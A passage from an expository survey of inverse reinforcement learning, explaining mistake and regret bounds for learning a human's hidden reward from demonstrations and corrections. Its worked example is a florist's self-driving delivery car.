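# Learning a Human's Hidden Reward from Corrections and Demonstrations: Bounds on Mistakes and Regret

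## The problem: a hidden reward and a human who steps in after mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores every situation the machine can be in, and the machine learns to act so that its score is high. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead watches a person act well and has to find a reward function under which those actions are the best available.

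The practical motive is that good reward functions are hard to write. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), which bounds the number of mistakes when tasks come in any order, gives the example of a self-driving car rewarded for getting into a parking space. The car might park successfully and still box in the vehicles next to it.

In the interactive version of the problem, a machine, called the learner, performs a long series of tasks for one human. The human cannot write the reward function down but can tell when the learner has done badly, and then shows what they would have done. Each demonstration rules out some of the rewards the human might have. The human cares about how often they have to step in and how much reward the learner's bad choices lose in total. Researchers have proved upper limits on both, many of which hold for any sequence of tasks.

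Suppose a florist owns a self-driving delivery car. She dislikes it driving past the school, which she would score at −0.8, and slightly dislikes it taking the cobbled lane, which shakes the flowers, at −0.1. The main road scores 0. The pair (−0.8, −0.1) is her *latent reward*, written θ*. The learner, here the car, knows only that each number lies between −1 and 1. Each delivery also has a *task reward* R, which the learner does know. When a wedding order is running late, R is 0.6 for the school street, the fastest way across town, and 0.2 for the lane. The florist judges the car by the sum θ* + R, which is then (−0.2, 0.1).

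Because θ* stays the same while R changes from one delivery to the next, anything the learner finds out about θ* stays useful. Amin and colleagues give the example of a working day, in which getting coffee, driving to work and dealing with co-workers each have their own goal, but the human has the same concerns about health, money and the law in all of them.

### Policies as vectors

A *state* is a situation the car can be in (here, the road it is on), and an *action* is a choice it can make there (a turning). A *policy* assigns one action to every state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward's weight by γ for each further step. The example here uses γ = 0.5, which is far lower than in any real application, to keep the arithmetic easy. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the first road the car enters has weight 0.5, the second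 0.25, the third 0.125, and so on.

From the depot the car can turn onto the main road, the school street or the lane. The lane leads to the main road or to the school street. The school street leads to the main road, where the car stays. If the car takes the lane and then the school street, it spends weight 0.5 in the lane, 0.25 on the school street and the remaining 0.25 on the main road. Those three numbers are the policy's *occupancy vector*. In symbols, the entry for state s is

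η(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · Pr(the car is in s at step t), with t = 1, 2, 3, …

Cevher (2025), in lecture slides for the Swiss university EPFL, reads the same quantity as a normalised, discounted frequency of visits. (His version starts the count at the starting state itself and keeps a separate entry for each pair of state and action. Neither choice affects what follows.)

The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward. It equals the dot product of reward and occupancy, which is each state's reward times its occupancy, summed over states. Lecture notes from UCSB give the one-line proof. The expected reward at step t is the sum over states s of Pr(the car is in s at step t) times the reward of s. We substitute this into the discounted sum over time and swap the order of the two sums, so that each state's reward moves outside the sum over time. The remaining sum over time is η(s).

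So the learner can ignore the roads and turnings. Its task gives it a set of vectors, one for each policy, and it has to pick the vector with the largest dot product with θ* + R. The florist's map allows six policies but only four different vectors, because a rule for leaving the lane makes no difference to a car that never enters it. Each policy's occupancies add up to 1, so raising the reward of every state by the same amount raises the value of every policy equally and doesn't change which policy is best. The main road can therefore have reward 0 without loss of generality, and its entry can be dropped.

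| Route | Occupancy (school street, lane) | Value if θ* were (0, 0) | Value to the florist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road only | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| School street, main road | (0.5, 0) | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Lane, main road | (0, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Lane, school street, main road | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |

The menu grows quickly on larger maps, and twenty states with two actions each already allow over a million policies. But each vector on the menu still has only twenty entries, and learning depends on that number, not on the number of policies. The learner can also find the best policy by linear programming, without listing the menu, because occupancies obey one linear equation per state, as Cevher's slides show. The total for a state equals (1 − γ) times the chance of starting there plus γ times the occupancy that flows in from other states and from itself. If the reward depends on a few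 features of a state, such as noise or nearness to pedestrians, the vectors can hold discounted feature totals instead, and the dimension d (the number of unknown components of θ*) falls to the number of features.

### What one demonstration rules out

In each round of Amin and colleagues' protocol, the learner receives a task, knowing everything about it except θ*, and proposes a policy. The human compares this policy with the best one available, and the *loss* is the difference in their values under the human's own reward. If the loss is at most a tolerance ε, the learner gets no feedback. If it exceeds ε, the round counts as a *mistake*, and the human demonstrates an optimal policy or at least provides its occupancy vector.

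On the wedding morning, the learner starts from the guess c = (0, 0) and sends the car past the school because that route has the highest value in the third column of the table. To the florist, that route is worth −0.10 and the lane 0.05, so the loss is 0.15. This exceeds her tolerance of 0.1, so she steps in and shows the learner the lane.

Write δ for her vector minus the learner's: (0, 0.5) − (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5). Her route is at least as good as the learner's by her own reward, so (θ* + R)·δ ≥ 0. With the numbers filled in, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the two unknown components,

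−0.5(θ₁ + 0.6) + 0.5(θ₂ + 0.2) ≥ 0, which simplifies to θ₂ − θ₁ ≥ 0.4.

Her true numbers give 0.7, which meets the condition, while the guess (0, 0) gives 0 and is ruled out. In the plane, the boundary of the condition is a slanted line, and every reward that meets the condition lies on one side of it. With more than two components, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a *cutting plane*, and the side that meets the condition is a *half-space*. Before the demonstration, θ* could lie anywhere in a square of area 4. Afterwards, the *knowledge set*, the set of rewards still consistent with all the feedback, has area 1.28. The learner can rule out a little more because the florist steps in only when the loss is above 0.1. This raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 and shrinks the area to 0.98, slightly under a quarter of the square.

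The same thing happens at every mistake, whatever the dimension. The human stepped in, so (θ* + R)·δ > ε. The learner had picked the best vector under its guess c, so (c + R)·δ ≤ 0. Subtract the second from the first and the task reward drops out:

(θ* − c)·δ > ε.

The true reward therefore lies strictly in the direction δ from the guess c, so the learner can discard everything on the other side of a cut through c. Much of the later theory is about choosing c so that any such cut removes a lot.

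The inequality (θ* + R)·δ ≥ 0 holds as long as the human does at least as well as the learner in each round, even if her choice is not optimal. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) make the same remark about their own method in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. Feedback that meets this weaker condition is a *correction*. If the florist had taken the main road instead of the lane, for example, she would have improved on the learner's route without finding the best one, and the learner would have correctly inferred that θ₁ ≤ −0.6. The inequality fails when the human does worse than the learner. Suppose the car proposes the lane one morning and the florist, distracted, drives past the school instead. The learner infers that θ₂ − θ₁ ≤ 0.4 and permanently rules out her actual preferences. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) raises this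 problem for cutting-plane methods.

Silence can also mislead, though more mildly. After the first demonstration, the learner might move its guess to (−0.5, 0.5), well inside what remains of the square. On another morning with the same R, it then picks the lane followed by the school street. The florist loses 0.05, which is within her tolerance, and says nothing. The car keeps driving past the school, and its guess about the lane still has the wrong sign. Amin and colleagues defend leaving the judgement to the human because the human only has to answer yes or no, and because a flaw the human fails to notice arguably should not count as a mistake. The second argument is fine for matters of taste but weaker for damage that comes to light months later.

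A related literature, online inverse optimization, models the problem with menus alone, without states or policies. Gupta and colleagues describe a hospital resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the attending physician picks, but never the physician's reasons. The learner sees the human's choice in every round, whether or not its recommendation was good. Like the florist's car, many learners in this literature are *proper*, meaning that they fix one estimate of the reward before they see the menu and then recommend the best item under that estimate.

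### Counting mistakes and adding up losses

*Regret* is the sum of the losses over all rounds, measured by the human's reward. The learner never observes any of these losses. A *mistake bound* is a limit on the number of mistakes that holds for every sequence of tasks. The standard account is Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), where an adversary may select the examples and their order. Littlestone also notes that, because the bound is so general, no one can predict when the mistakes will happen. The adversary can repeat one easy task a thousand times before presenting the hard ones, so a learner with a bound of ten mistakes may make none in its first year and still make all ten later.

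A mistake bound at a single tolerance says little about regret. If losses never exceed 1 and the learner makes at most M mistakes at tolerance ε, its regret over T rounds is at most M + εT, and the second term grows for ever. To do better one has to look at all tolerances together. Let M(u) be the number of rounds with loss above u. For losses between 0 and 1,

total loss = the area under the curve M(u) as u runs from 0 to 1.

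*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) uses this identity, which is usually called the layer cake. To prove it, we draw a bar of height 1 over 0 ≤ u < ℓ for each round with loss ℓ, so that the bar's area is ℓ. We then stack the bars of all the rounds. The height of the stack at u is the number of rounds with loss above u, which is M(u), and the area of the stack is the sum of the losses.

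If four rounds have losses of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, then three have a loss above u when u is below 0.1, two when u is between 0.1 and 0.3, one when u is between 0.3 and 0.5, and none when u is 0.5 or more. The area under the graph of this count against u is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.9, which equals the sum of the losses.

The shape of M(u) near u = 0 determines whether regret stays finite. Suppose a learner satisfies M(u) ≤ C·ln(1/u) for every u. The area under this bound is C, so the learner's regret never exceeds C, however many rounds there are. If we know only that M(u) ≤ C/u², the area is infinite, and regret is limited to about 2√(CT) only because M(u) cannot exceed T. These regret bounds require the same learner to satisfy the bound on M(u) at every u, and a learner tuned to ε = 0.1 may have a good bound at 0.1 but no useful bound at 0.01.

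Conversely, finite regret implies finitely many mistakes at every tolerance u. Each round with loss above u adds more than u to the regret, so a learner with regret at most B has at most B/u such rounds.

### Two classical mistake bounds

Work on hidden rewards repeatedly reuses two old proofs with small changes. Both are about a learner that answers yes-or-no questions and is told after each answer whether it was right.

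The first is the *halving algorithm*, which Littlestone states in general form and traces to work from 1972. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. It answers each question by majority vote of the remaining hypotheses, then removes those that voted wrongly. When the learner makes a mistake, the majority was wrong, so it removes at least half of the list, but never the true hypothesis. If the list starts with N hypotheses, only the true one remains after at most log₂ N mistakes, and the learner makes no more. The proof still works if the learner revises its list only after mistakes, so the algorithm suits a human who speaks up only when something has gone wrong.

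Suppose each of the florist's two numbers is one of 21 multiples of 0.1, and the question each morning is whether she would accept the school street. There are 21 × 21 = 441 candidate pairs, and log₂ 441 is about 8.8, so the car makes at most 8 mistakes. With twenty preferences instead of two, the limit rises to only 87, but the list then has about 3 × 10²⁶ entries, too many for any computer to take the vote that halving requires. The most mistakes halving can make is sometimes well below log₂ N. Littlestone shows that if each hypothesis answers yes to exactly one question, different for each, the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake however long the list.

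Dewasurendra's proof for hidden rewards uses the same structure in reverse. The total weight of the hypotheses never grows, while the weight of a nearly correct hypothesis doubles with every bad enough mistake.

The second proof belongs to the *perceptron*, a classifier that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. The learner keeps a weight vector w, which starts at zero. Each question is a vector x with a correct label y, either +1 or −1, and the learner answers with the sign of w·x. After a mistake it adds y·x to w. Suppose every x has length at most r, and some unit vector v gets every answer right with room to spare, so that y(v·x) ≥ ρ each time. The number ρ is the *margin*. After M mistakes:

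- Each update raises v·w by at least ρ, so v·w ≥ Mρ, and the length of w is at least Mρ as well.
- Each update changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) plus the squared length of x. The first term is zero or negative, since the learner had just answered wrongly, and the second is at most r². So the squared length of w is at most Mr².

Together these give Mρ ≤ r√M, so M ≤ r²/ρ². *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) presents the result in this form. The argument comes from *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (Novikoff, 1963), the written version of a talk given in April 1962. Novikoff complained that people kept re-proving the theorem at needless length. His proof shows that the squared length of w grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of corrections, but at most in proportion to the number of corrections, so that number must be finite.

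The perceptron needs no list of hypotheses, and its mistake bound does not depend on the dimension. It also fits the hidden-reward problem with little change. If there is no task reward and θ* and the vectors on the menu have length at most 1, the learner can add δ, the human's vector minus the learner's, to w after each mistake. Then w·δ ≤ 0 because the learner picked the best item under w, and θ*·δ > ε because the round was a mistake. The length of δ is at most 2. The perceptron proof therefore applies with r = 2 and ρ = ε, and the learner makes fewer than 4/ε² mistakes. At a tolerance of 0.1, that is at most 399 mistakes, however many preferences the human has. Making the tolerance ten times smaller raises the limit about a hundredfold.

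## 2000–2017: when demonstrations determine the reward and when they cannot

A learner that has stopped making mistakes may still have the wrong guess for θ*, because its tasks may never have revealed the error. The first papers on inverse reinforcement learning studied the simplest form of this problem, in which there is no task reward and the human shows a complete policy in a single *environment* (the states, the actions and the rules for moving between states, without any reward).

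Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that make a given policy π optimal. Suppose the human departs from π for one step by taking some action a, and then goes back to π. If π is optimal, no such departure raises the value from any state, and it turns out that checking these one-step departures is enough. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π, and Pₐ the same matrix for a human who takes action a. Then the reward θ makes π optimal exactly when

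(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹θ ≥ 0 for every action a.

The product (I − γP)⁻¹θ gives the discounted reward the human collects from each state by following π. Multiplying it by P − Pₐ compares the expected value of the next state under π with that under a. Each state and action gives one linear inequality, so the rewards that satisfy them all form a region with flat sides. This region always contains the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. If it contains θ, it also contains every positive multiple of θ.

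Rewards unrelated to the true one are more troublesome. Suppose that on quiet days, with no task reward, the florist always drives along the main road. This fits her latent reward of (−0.8, −0.1) for the school street and the lane, but it fits (−0.1, −0.8) equally well, the reward of someone who hates cobbles and hardly minds the school. Then roadworks close the main road at the depot, and the car has to start on one of the other two streets. To the florist, the lane followed by the main road is worth −0.05 and the school street followed by the main road −0.40. Under the other reward, these values are swapped. A learner that had settled on that reward, which fits every demonstration perfectly, would drive past the school and lose 0.35 under the florist's true reward.

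Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the candidates. They picked the reward that maximized the total margin by which the human's actions beat the next-best actions, minus a penalty that pushes most states' rewards to zero. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this rule recovers a reward from one environment. On a grid of 100 squares, they gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest 0. They tried 100 random layouts of walls and ten penalty strengths, and even the best combination misjudged its worst square by more than 5 on average. That is a larger error than a learner could make by guessing 5 for every square without watching anyone.

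### Copying without knowing the reward

A learner doesn't need to know the reward if it only has to act in the environment where it watched the human. If its occupancy vector equals the human's, it earns the same reward as the human, whatever the reward function is. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to build an algorithm for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They showed that the algorithm stops after a small number of iterations with a policy that scores nearly as well as the human's under the human's reward, even though it may never identify that reward.

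One version of the algorithm starts from any policy and computes the gap g, the human's vector minus the learner's. The learner finds the policy that would be best if g were the reward, then mixes it with its current policy in the proportion that brings the mixture's vector closest to the human's. It then recomputes g and repeats. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one of the policies at random before it starts acting.

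A short calculation bounds the number of rounds. Let h be the human's vector minus that of the newly found policy. This policy is the best one for g, so it scores at least as well on g as the human's policy does, which means g·h ≤ 0. If the mixture gives the new policy weight w, the squared length of the gap is therefore at most (1 − w)²|g|² + w²|h|². With the best choice of w, the new gap g′ satisfies

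1/|g′|² ≥ 1/|g|² + 1/|h|².

Two occupancy vectors are never more than √2 apart, so 1/|g|² grows by at least ½ per round, and the gap |g| shrinks to ε within 2/ε² rounds. For ε = 0.1, that is at most 200 rounds of computation, which require no effort from the human.

The human has to provide more demonstrations instead. If traffic is unpredictable, one trip is only a sample of the human's occupancy vector, so the learner has to average many trips. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, ln(2d/δ)/(2τ²) trips are enough to bring all d components within τ of their true values with probability 1 − δ. For τ = 0.05 and 95% certainty, this is 1,337 trips with twenty components and only 1,798 with two hundred. If the absolute values of the reward's components add up to at most 1, this sampling error reduces the value the learner achieves by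 at most τ.

In 2007, Syed and Schapire treated the problem as a game in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the reward under which that policy compares worst with the human's. The learner can always do as well as the human by copying, and sometimes it can do better. Suppose it knows that the florist dislikes both side streets and that the sizes of the two dislikes add up to 1. One day she is distracted and takes the lane and then the school street, with occupancies (0.25, 0.5). The main road beats her route by at least 0.25 however the dislike is divided between the two streets. The standard method for solving such games shifts the opponent's weight after each round towards the features on which the learner did worst, and needs a number of rounds proportional to (ln d)/ε².

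This approach works until roadworks close the main road. A learner that has only matched the florist's occupancies there has no reward it can use to choose another route. Amin and colleagues raise the same objection to the earlier literature as a whole, including work with data from several environments, because its methods were designed to reproduce behaviour in the environments shown rather than to act well in new tasks.

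### Choosing what to watch

Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the human. They distinguished pairs of rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, which the learner doesn't need to tell apart, from pairs that agree only in the environments it has seen so far. Their example is a maze in which someone always walks to a square x by the shortest path. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or a square y on the way is rewarding too, but less so. The learner can find out which by moving the walls. In one arrangement, the walker goes to y instead of x when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. If every further step multiplies a reward by 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x.

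If the learner can build any environment it likes, it needs only O(log(d/ε)) demonstrations to find the reward to within ε. It first runs a knockout tournament, pairing off the states and letting the human, in either state of a pair, choose between staying and crossing to the other. One demonstration settles all the pairs at once, so with twenty states the learner finds the best in five demonstrations and the worst in another five. In every other state, it then offers the human a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the human is indifferent determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A binary search for this α, run in all the states at once, takes six more demonstrations to reach an accuracy of 0.01, for a total of sixteen.

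The scale from 0 to 1 is a convention. Without task rewards, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each never changes anyone's behaviour, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same preferences. No experiment can rule out the all-zero reward either, because a human who cares about nothing may behave in any way, including exactly like the florist. Amin and Singh therefore let their algorithm give any answer when the human has this reward.

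Amin and Singh acknowledge that a learner can rarely change the environment at will. For a limited list of environments, they propose a greedy rule, which picks the environment that rules out the largest volume of rewards when the human's behaviour there is as uninformative as possible. After n·ln 100 demonstrations, or about 4.6n, the greedy learner is guaranteed to rule out at least 99% of the volume that the best plan can guarantee to rule out with n. Computing the greedy choice exactly usually takes too much computation, so they approximate it using samples of environments and rewards.

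### What a task reward adds

In 2017, Amin and colleagues added the task reward R. Because R has fixed units, rescaling the latent reward can now change which route is best. Suppose another driver dislikes both side streets half as much as the florist does, with a latent reward of (−0.4, −0.05). Without task rewards, the two would always agree on the best route. But on the wedding morning, the florist takes the lane and then the main road, while the other driver takes the lane and then the school street.

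Two latent rewards θ and θ′ have the same optimal policies in every task if and only if they differ by the same constant c in every state.

Rewards that differ by a constant are equivalent, because the constant changes the value of every policy equally. For the converse, suppose that θ − θ′ is not the same in every state. With the task reward R = −θ′, a human with reward θ′ has a total reward of zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. A human with reward θ has the total θ − θ′, which is lower in some state i than in some other state j. In an environment where the human can stay in i or move permanently to j, staying is optimal under θ′ but not under θ, so the two rewards are not equivalent.

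In this proof the human with θ′ is indifferent and might happen to move to j, as the human with θ does. The task reward R = −(θ + θ′)/2 removes this indifference. The total reward becomes (θ − θ′)/2 for the human with θ and the negative of that for the human with θ′, so one strictly prefers to move and the other strictly prefers to stay. Therefore, whenever two latent rewards differ by more than a constant, some task makes the people who hold them do opposite things, and a learner that can choose its tasks can tell them apart.

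### Seven demonstrations for any number of states

The learner removes the constant by fixing the reward of one reference state at 0, as with the main road. It then uses the same environment for every demonstration, and only the task reward changes. The human starts in a random state other than the reference state. One action keeps the human there, and the other leads to the reference state, where the human remains.

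In each state s, the human compares θ*(s) + R(s) for staying with 0 for leaving. If the demonstration has zero occupancy in s, the human left at once, and θ*(s) ≤ −R(s). Otherwise θ*(s) ≥ −R(s). The learner sets R(s) so that −R(s) lies in the middle of the range still possible for θ*(s), and each demonstration halves that range. The ranges start at −1 to 1, so after k demonstrations the midpoint of a range is within 2⁻ᵏ of the truth. An accuracy of ε therefore takes log₂(1/ε) demonstrations, rounded up. Six would leave an error of up to 0.016, and seven bring it down to 0.008, so ε = 0.01 takes seven. Here is the search for the florist's −0.8 and −0.1, rounded to three decimals:

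| Demonstration | R, school street | Florist | Range left for θ₁ | R, lane | Florist | Range left for θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | leaves | −1 to 0 | 0 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | leaves | −1 to −0.5 | 0.5 | stays | −0.5 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | leaves | −1 to −0.75 | 0.25 | stays | −0.25 to 0 |
| 4 | 0.875 | stays | −0.875 to −0.75 | 0.125 | stays | −0.125 to 0 |
| 5 | 0.813 | stays | −0.813 to −0.75 | 0.063 | leaves | −0.125 to −0.063 |
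| 6 | 0.781 | leaves | −0.813 to −0.781 | 0.094 | leaves | −0.125 to −0.094 |
| 7 | 0.797 | leaves | −0.813 to −0.797 | 0.109 | stays | −0.109 to −0.094 |

The midpoints are −0.805 and −0.102.

The number of states doesn't appear in the bound because a demonstration here is a whole policy, which gives the human's answer to one question in every state. The human's work still grows with the size of the town. If each demonstration were a single trip from one street, the florist would need 7 × 20 = 140 demonstrations for a town with twenty streets besides the main road.

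The search also relies on fine judgement. In the seventh demonstration, the florist has to notice that staying on the school street is worse than leaving by 0.003. Overlooking a small difference causes only a small error, though. If she misses the difference of 0.05 in the third demonstration and stays, the range becomes −0.75 to −0.5, which no longer contains her true number. She then leaves in every later demonstration, so the search closes in on −0.75, and the estimate ends up wrong by about 0.05, the difference she overlooked. A slip in the first demonstration would cause a much larger error, because the search would close in on 0 and no later demonstration could correct it.

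### When the environment is fixed

Few towns offer a way to stay put in every street. Amin and colleagues also consider a fixed environment where the learner chooses only the task rewards, for example by promising the florist a bonus for using a particular street. What the learner can find out then depends on the available occupancy vectors. If no route used the cobbled lane, no bonus would reveal how she feels about cobbles. More generally, if every available vector has the same dot product with some direction v, moving θ* along v never changes a choice.

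The *spread* of a menu measures how far it is from this situation. Subtract the average of the K vectors from each of them, pick a direction, and measure how far each remainder reaches along it. Square these lengths, add them up and take the square root. The spread is the smallest result that any direction gives. (In matrix terms, it is the d-th largest singular value.)

The learner sets R = −c, where c is its current guess. By its own estimate every option is then worth zero, and it may pick any of them. To the human, an option x is worth y·x, where y = θ* − c is the learner's error. The squared deviations of these K values from their average add up to at least |y|² times the squared spread. The squared differences over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs of options add up to K times the squared deviations, so the values of at least one pair differ by |y| · spread · √(2/(K − 1)) or more. If this exceeds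 the tolerance ε, the worst option on the menu is a mistake, and the human will correct it. The learner updates its guess with an ellipsoid algorithm, which can make only O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes before it runs out of them. By then, each component of the guess is within

ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread

of the truth.

The florist's four occupancy vectors have a spread of 0.37, so the formula gives a guarantee of 3.3ε. The argument also works for any selection of options from the menu. If the learner leaves out the route that takes the lane and then the main road, the remaining three vectors give a better guarantee of 2.8ε. At the florist's tolerance of 0.1, the learner is guaranteed to estimate each of her numbers to within 0.28. That is enough to tell that she minds the school, but not whether she likes or dislikes the lane.

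The theorem guarantees only that some way of breaking the ties leads to this result. A learner partway through cannot yet identify the option the human likes least, and it gets no feedback if it picks a good one. A random choice is the worst of K options with probability at least 1/K in each round, but that bound is tiny when K is in the millions.

### Asking about one state at a time

In 2013, Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose only which state to ask about. The environment is fixed, there is no task reward, and the learner has a finite list of candidate rewards, each with a probability. It finds the state where the candidates' recommended actions, weighted by probability, are most divided, and asks the human what to do there. It then raises the probability of the candidates that predicted the answer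 and lowers the rest. This resembles the halving algorithm, but it never permanently eliminates a candidate, so the learner can recover from a wrong answer.

After t questions, the most probable of N candidates is the wrong one with probability at most N(1 − λ)ᵗ. The rate λ depends on how evenly the questions divide the candidates and on how often the human errs. If every state has two actions, the human picks the better one nine times out of ten, and the learner cautiously assumes three out of four, then λ is at most 0.1. With 441 candidates, it then takes at least 87 questions to bring the bound below 5%. If the human never erred and every question halved the list, nine questions would be enough to identify the right candidate. The bound requires the learner to overestimate the human's error rate, because λ is zero if the learner assumes exactly the right one. Melo and Lopes used exactly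 the right rate in their simulations, so they test the algorithm but not this bound. With 500 candidates, the algorithm was slightly more accurate than two earlier methods at predicting the human's actions, but the policies it learned were hardly any better.

The proof also requires a path between any two states along which only one candidate changes its recommendation at each step. This condition fails if the list covers every possible policy, because the human's answer in one state then reveals nothing about any other. The learner has to ask about every state, and choosing questions carefully barely reduces their number. A more serious limitation is that all the questions are about a single environment. Melo and Lopes merge candidates that recommend the same actions throughout that environment, so their learner could finish with complete confidence without having determined whether the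 florist minds the school more than the cobbles.

### Later results on which rewards can be identified

A human's occasional second-best choices can help the learner if it knows the pattern behind them. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies a human who chooses at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with an action's long-run value divided by a known "temperature" τ. Under a constant reward, such a human would pick every action equally often, so a constant reward no longer explains purposeful behaviour. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point, countering the common belief that rewards are never identifiable.

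Even so, perfect knowledge of the human's choice probabilities π(a|s) in one environment leaves a good deal open. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of one number v(s) per state, exactly one reward produces these probabilities and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = τ·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(the expected v of the next state).

The probabilities show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers because they add up to 1 in each state, so n unknowns remain. The popular maximum-entropy methods in effect set v to a constant. Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that the human doesn't look ahead.

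Observing the human in varied settings again resolves the ambiguity. If the learner watches the same human in two environments, or with two different discount factors, each setting has its own unknown v, but the reward f is the same in both. Setting the two expressions for f equal gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors, or sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant, which Amin and colleagues also had to leave undetermined. The learner must know how the human errs, because without any such assumption no amount of behaviour separates the reward from the errors.

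In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse and colleagues generalise the question by treating each kind of feedback as a function that turns a reward into data. If the function turns two rewards into the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if both rewards lead to the same decisions in the task the learner will use the reward for.

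Lazzati and Metelli start from the case where it does matter, when several rewards fit everything the learner has seen but lead to different policies in a new environment, and no further demonstrations are available. They propose a criterion for choosing a policy in this case. The florist's car faces the same problem on the morning of the roadworks if it has only seen her take the main road.

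## 2010–2015: the first learners corrected only when they did badly

A learner that has run out of demonstrations can still improve if the human watches it work and helps when it does badly. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) turned this into a protocol and bounded the amount of help. The learner acts from some starting state until the episode ends. The teacher then supplies a *trace* only if they believe they have a better policy. A trace records the states, actions and rewards that the teacher's policy produces from the same starting state. That policy doesn't have to be optimal, but the bound counts only *valid* traces, where the teacher's policy has a value more than ε above the learner's.

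At first the learner in this protocol knows neither how its actions change the state nor what rewards they bring. The reward is not hidden, however, because the learner sees every reward it receives and every reward in a trace. Walsh and colleagues say that seeing the rewards sets their problem apart from inverse reinforcement learning. Most of their examples are about dynamics, such as the conditions under which an action works.

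Their learner keeps a model of its environment and follows the policy that is best according to the model. The method that builds the model must have a mistake bound of Littlestone's kind, so it can make only a limited number of wrong predictions. If the learner's policy is worth something quite different in reality than in the model, the learner will probably run into one of the model's errors while acting. Suppose instead that the two values agree to within ε/2, but the teacher's policy is really worth over ε more than the learner's. Then

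teacher's value in the model ≤ learner's value in the model ≤ learner's true value + ε/2 < teacher's true value − ε/2.

The first inequality holds because the learner chose the best policy in its model. The model therefore undervalues the teacher's policy by more than ε/2, so it must be wrong about something the teacher is likely to encounter, and the trace will probably reveal it. Valid traces reduce the limited number of errors left in the model, and with high probability the number of such traces is at most polynomial in the size of the environment's description.

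A teacher can spare a learner many failed attempts. On a combination lock with 20 tumblers of two positions each, a learner on its own may have to try most of the 1,048,576 settings, because a failed attempt rules out only the setting it tried. One trace from the teacher reveals a setting that works. If some tumblers don't matter, the learner starts by assuming that they all do, and later traces show it which ones to ignore. Walsh and colleagues limit the number of traces to one per tumbler, or 20.

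They also tested the protocol on a small Lego robot that had to pick up and deliver a passenger. A person drove the robot to produce each trace, and the test ended when the robot had completed the task twice on its own. It needed 5 traces when it was given the effects of walls on its movements in advance, and 10 when it had to learn them too.

If the traces contained no rewards, this argument would fail for the reward part of the model, because the learner could not tell which of its reward predictions were wrong. When the reward is hidden, the learner has only the human's choices to learn it from.

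### Corrections that need not be optimal

Two years later, *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) gave a regret bound for a learner that never sees a reward and may never see an optimal choice. In each round of *coactive learning*, the learner receives a menu of options and proposes one. The human returns an option they like better, if there is one. For example, a search engine lists results A, B, C and D, and the human clicks on B and D. The learner infers that the human would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. This is probably not the best possible ranking, since the human never looked at most of the web. The human can't search through all the options, so the learner does the searching and uses the human's corrections to learn what they like.

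The bound has to depend on how good the corrections are. Call the value of the human's option minus that of the learner's option the *gain*. Feedback is *strictly α-informative*, for some α between 0 and 1, if the gain is always at least α times the loss. With α = ½, every correction recovers at least half of what the learner's choice cost the human. People won't always manage this, so Shivaswamy and Joachims add a *slack* ξ for each round:

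gain = α · loss − ξ.

In 2012 they wrote this as an inequality with slacks of at least zero. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, the journal version, use the equation and allow negative slack, so a generous correction can make up for a poor one. Any behaviour fits the equation for any α if the slacks are chosen to match. Here are four things that could happen on the florist's wedding morning:

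| Car's route | Florist's response | Loss | Gain | Slack for α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School street, main road | takes the lane, then the main road | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.075 |
| School street, main road | takes the main road only | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.025 |
| Main road only | says nothing | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Lane, main road | is distracted and drives past the school | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

### Two updates by hand

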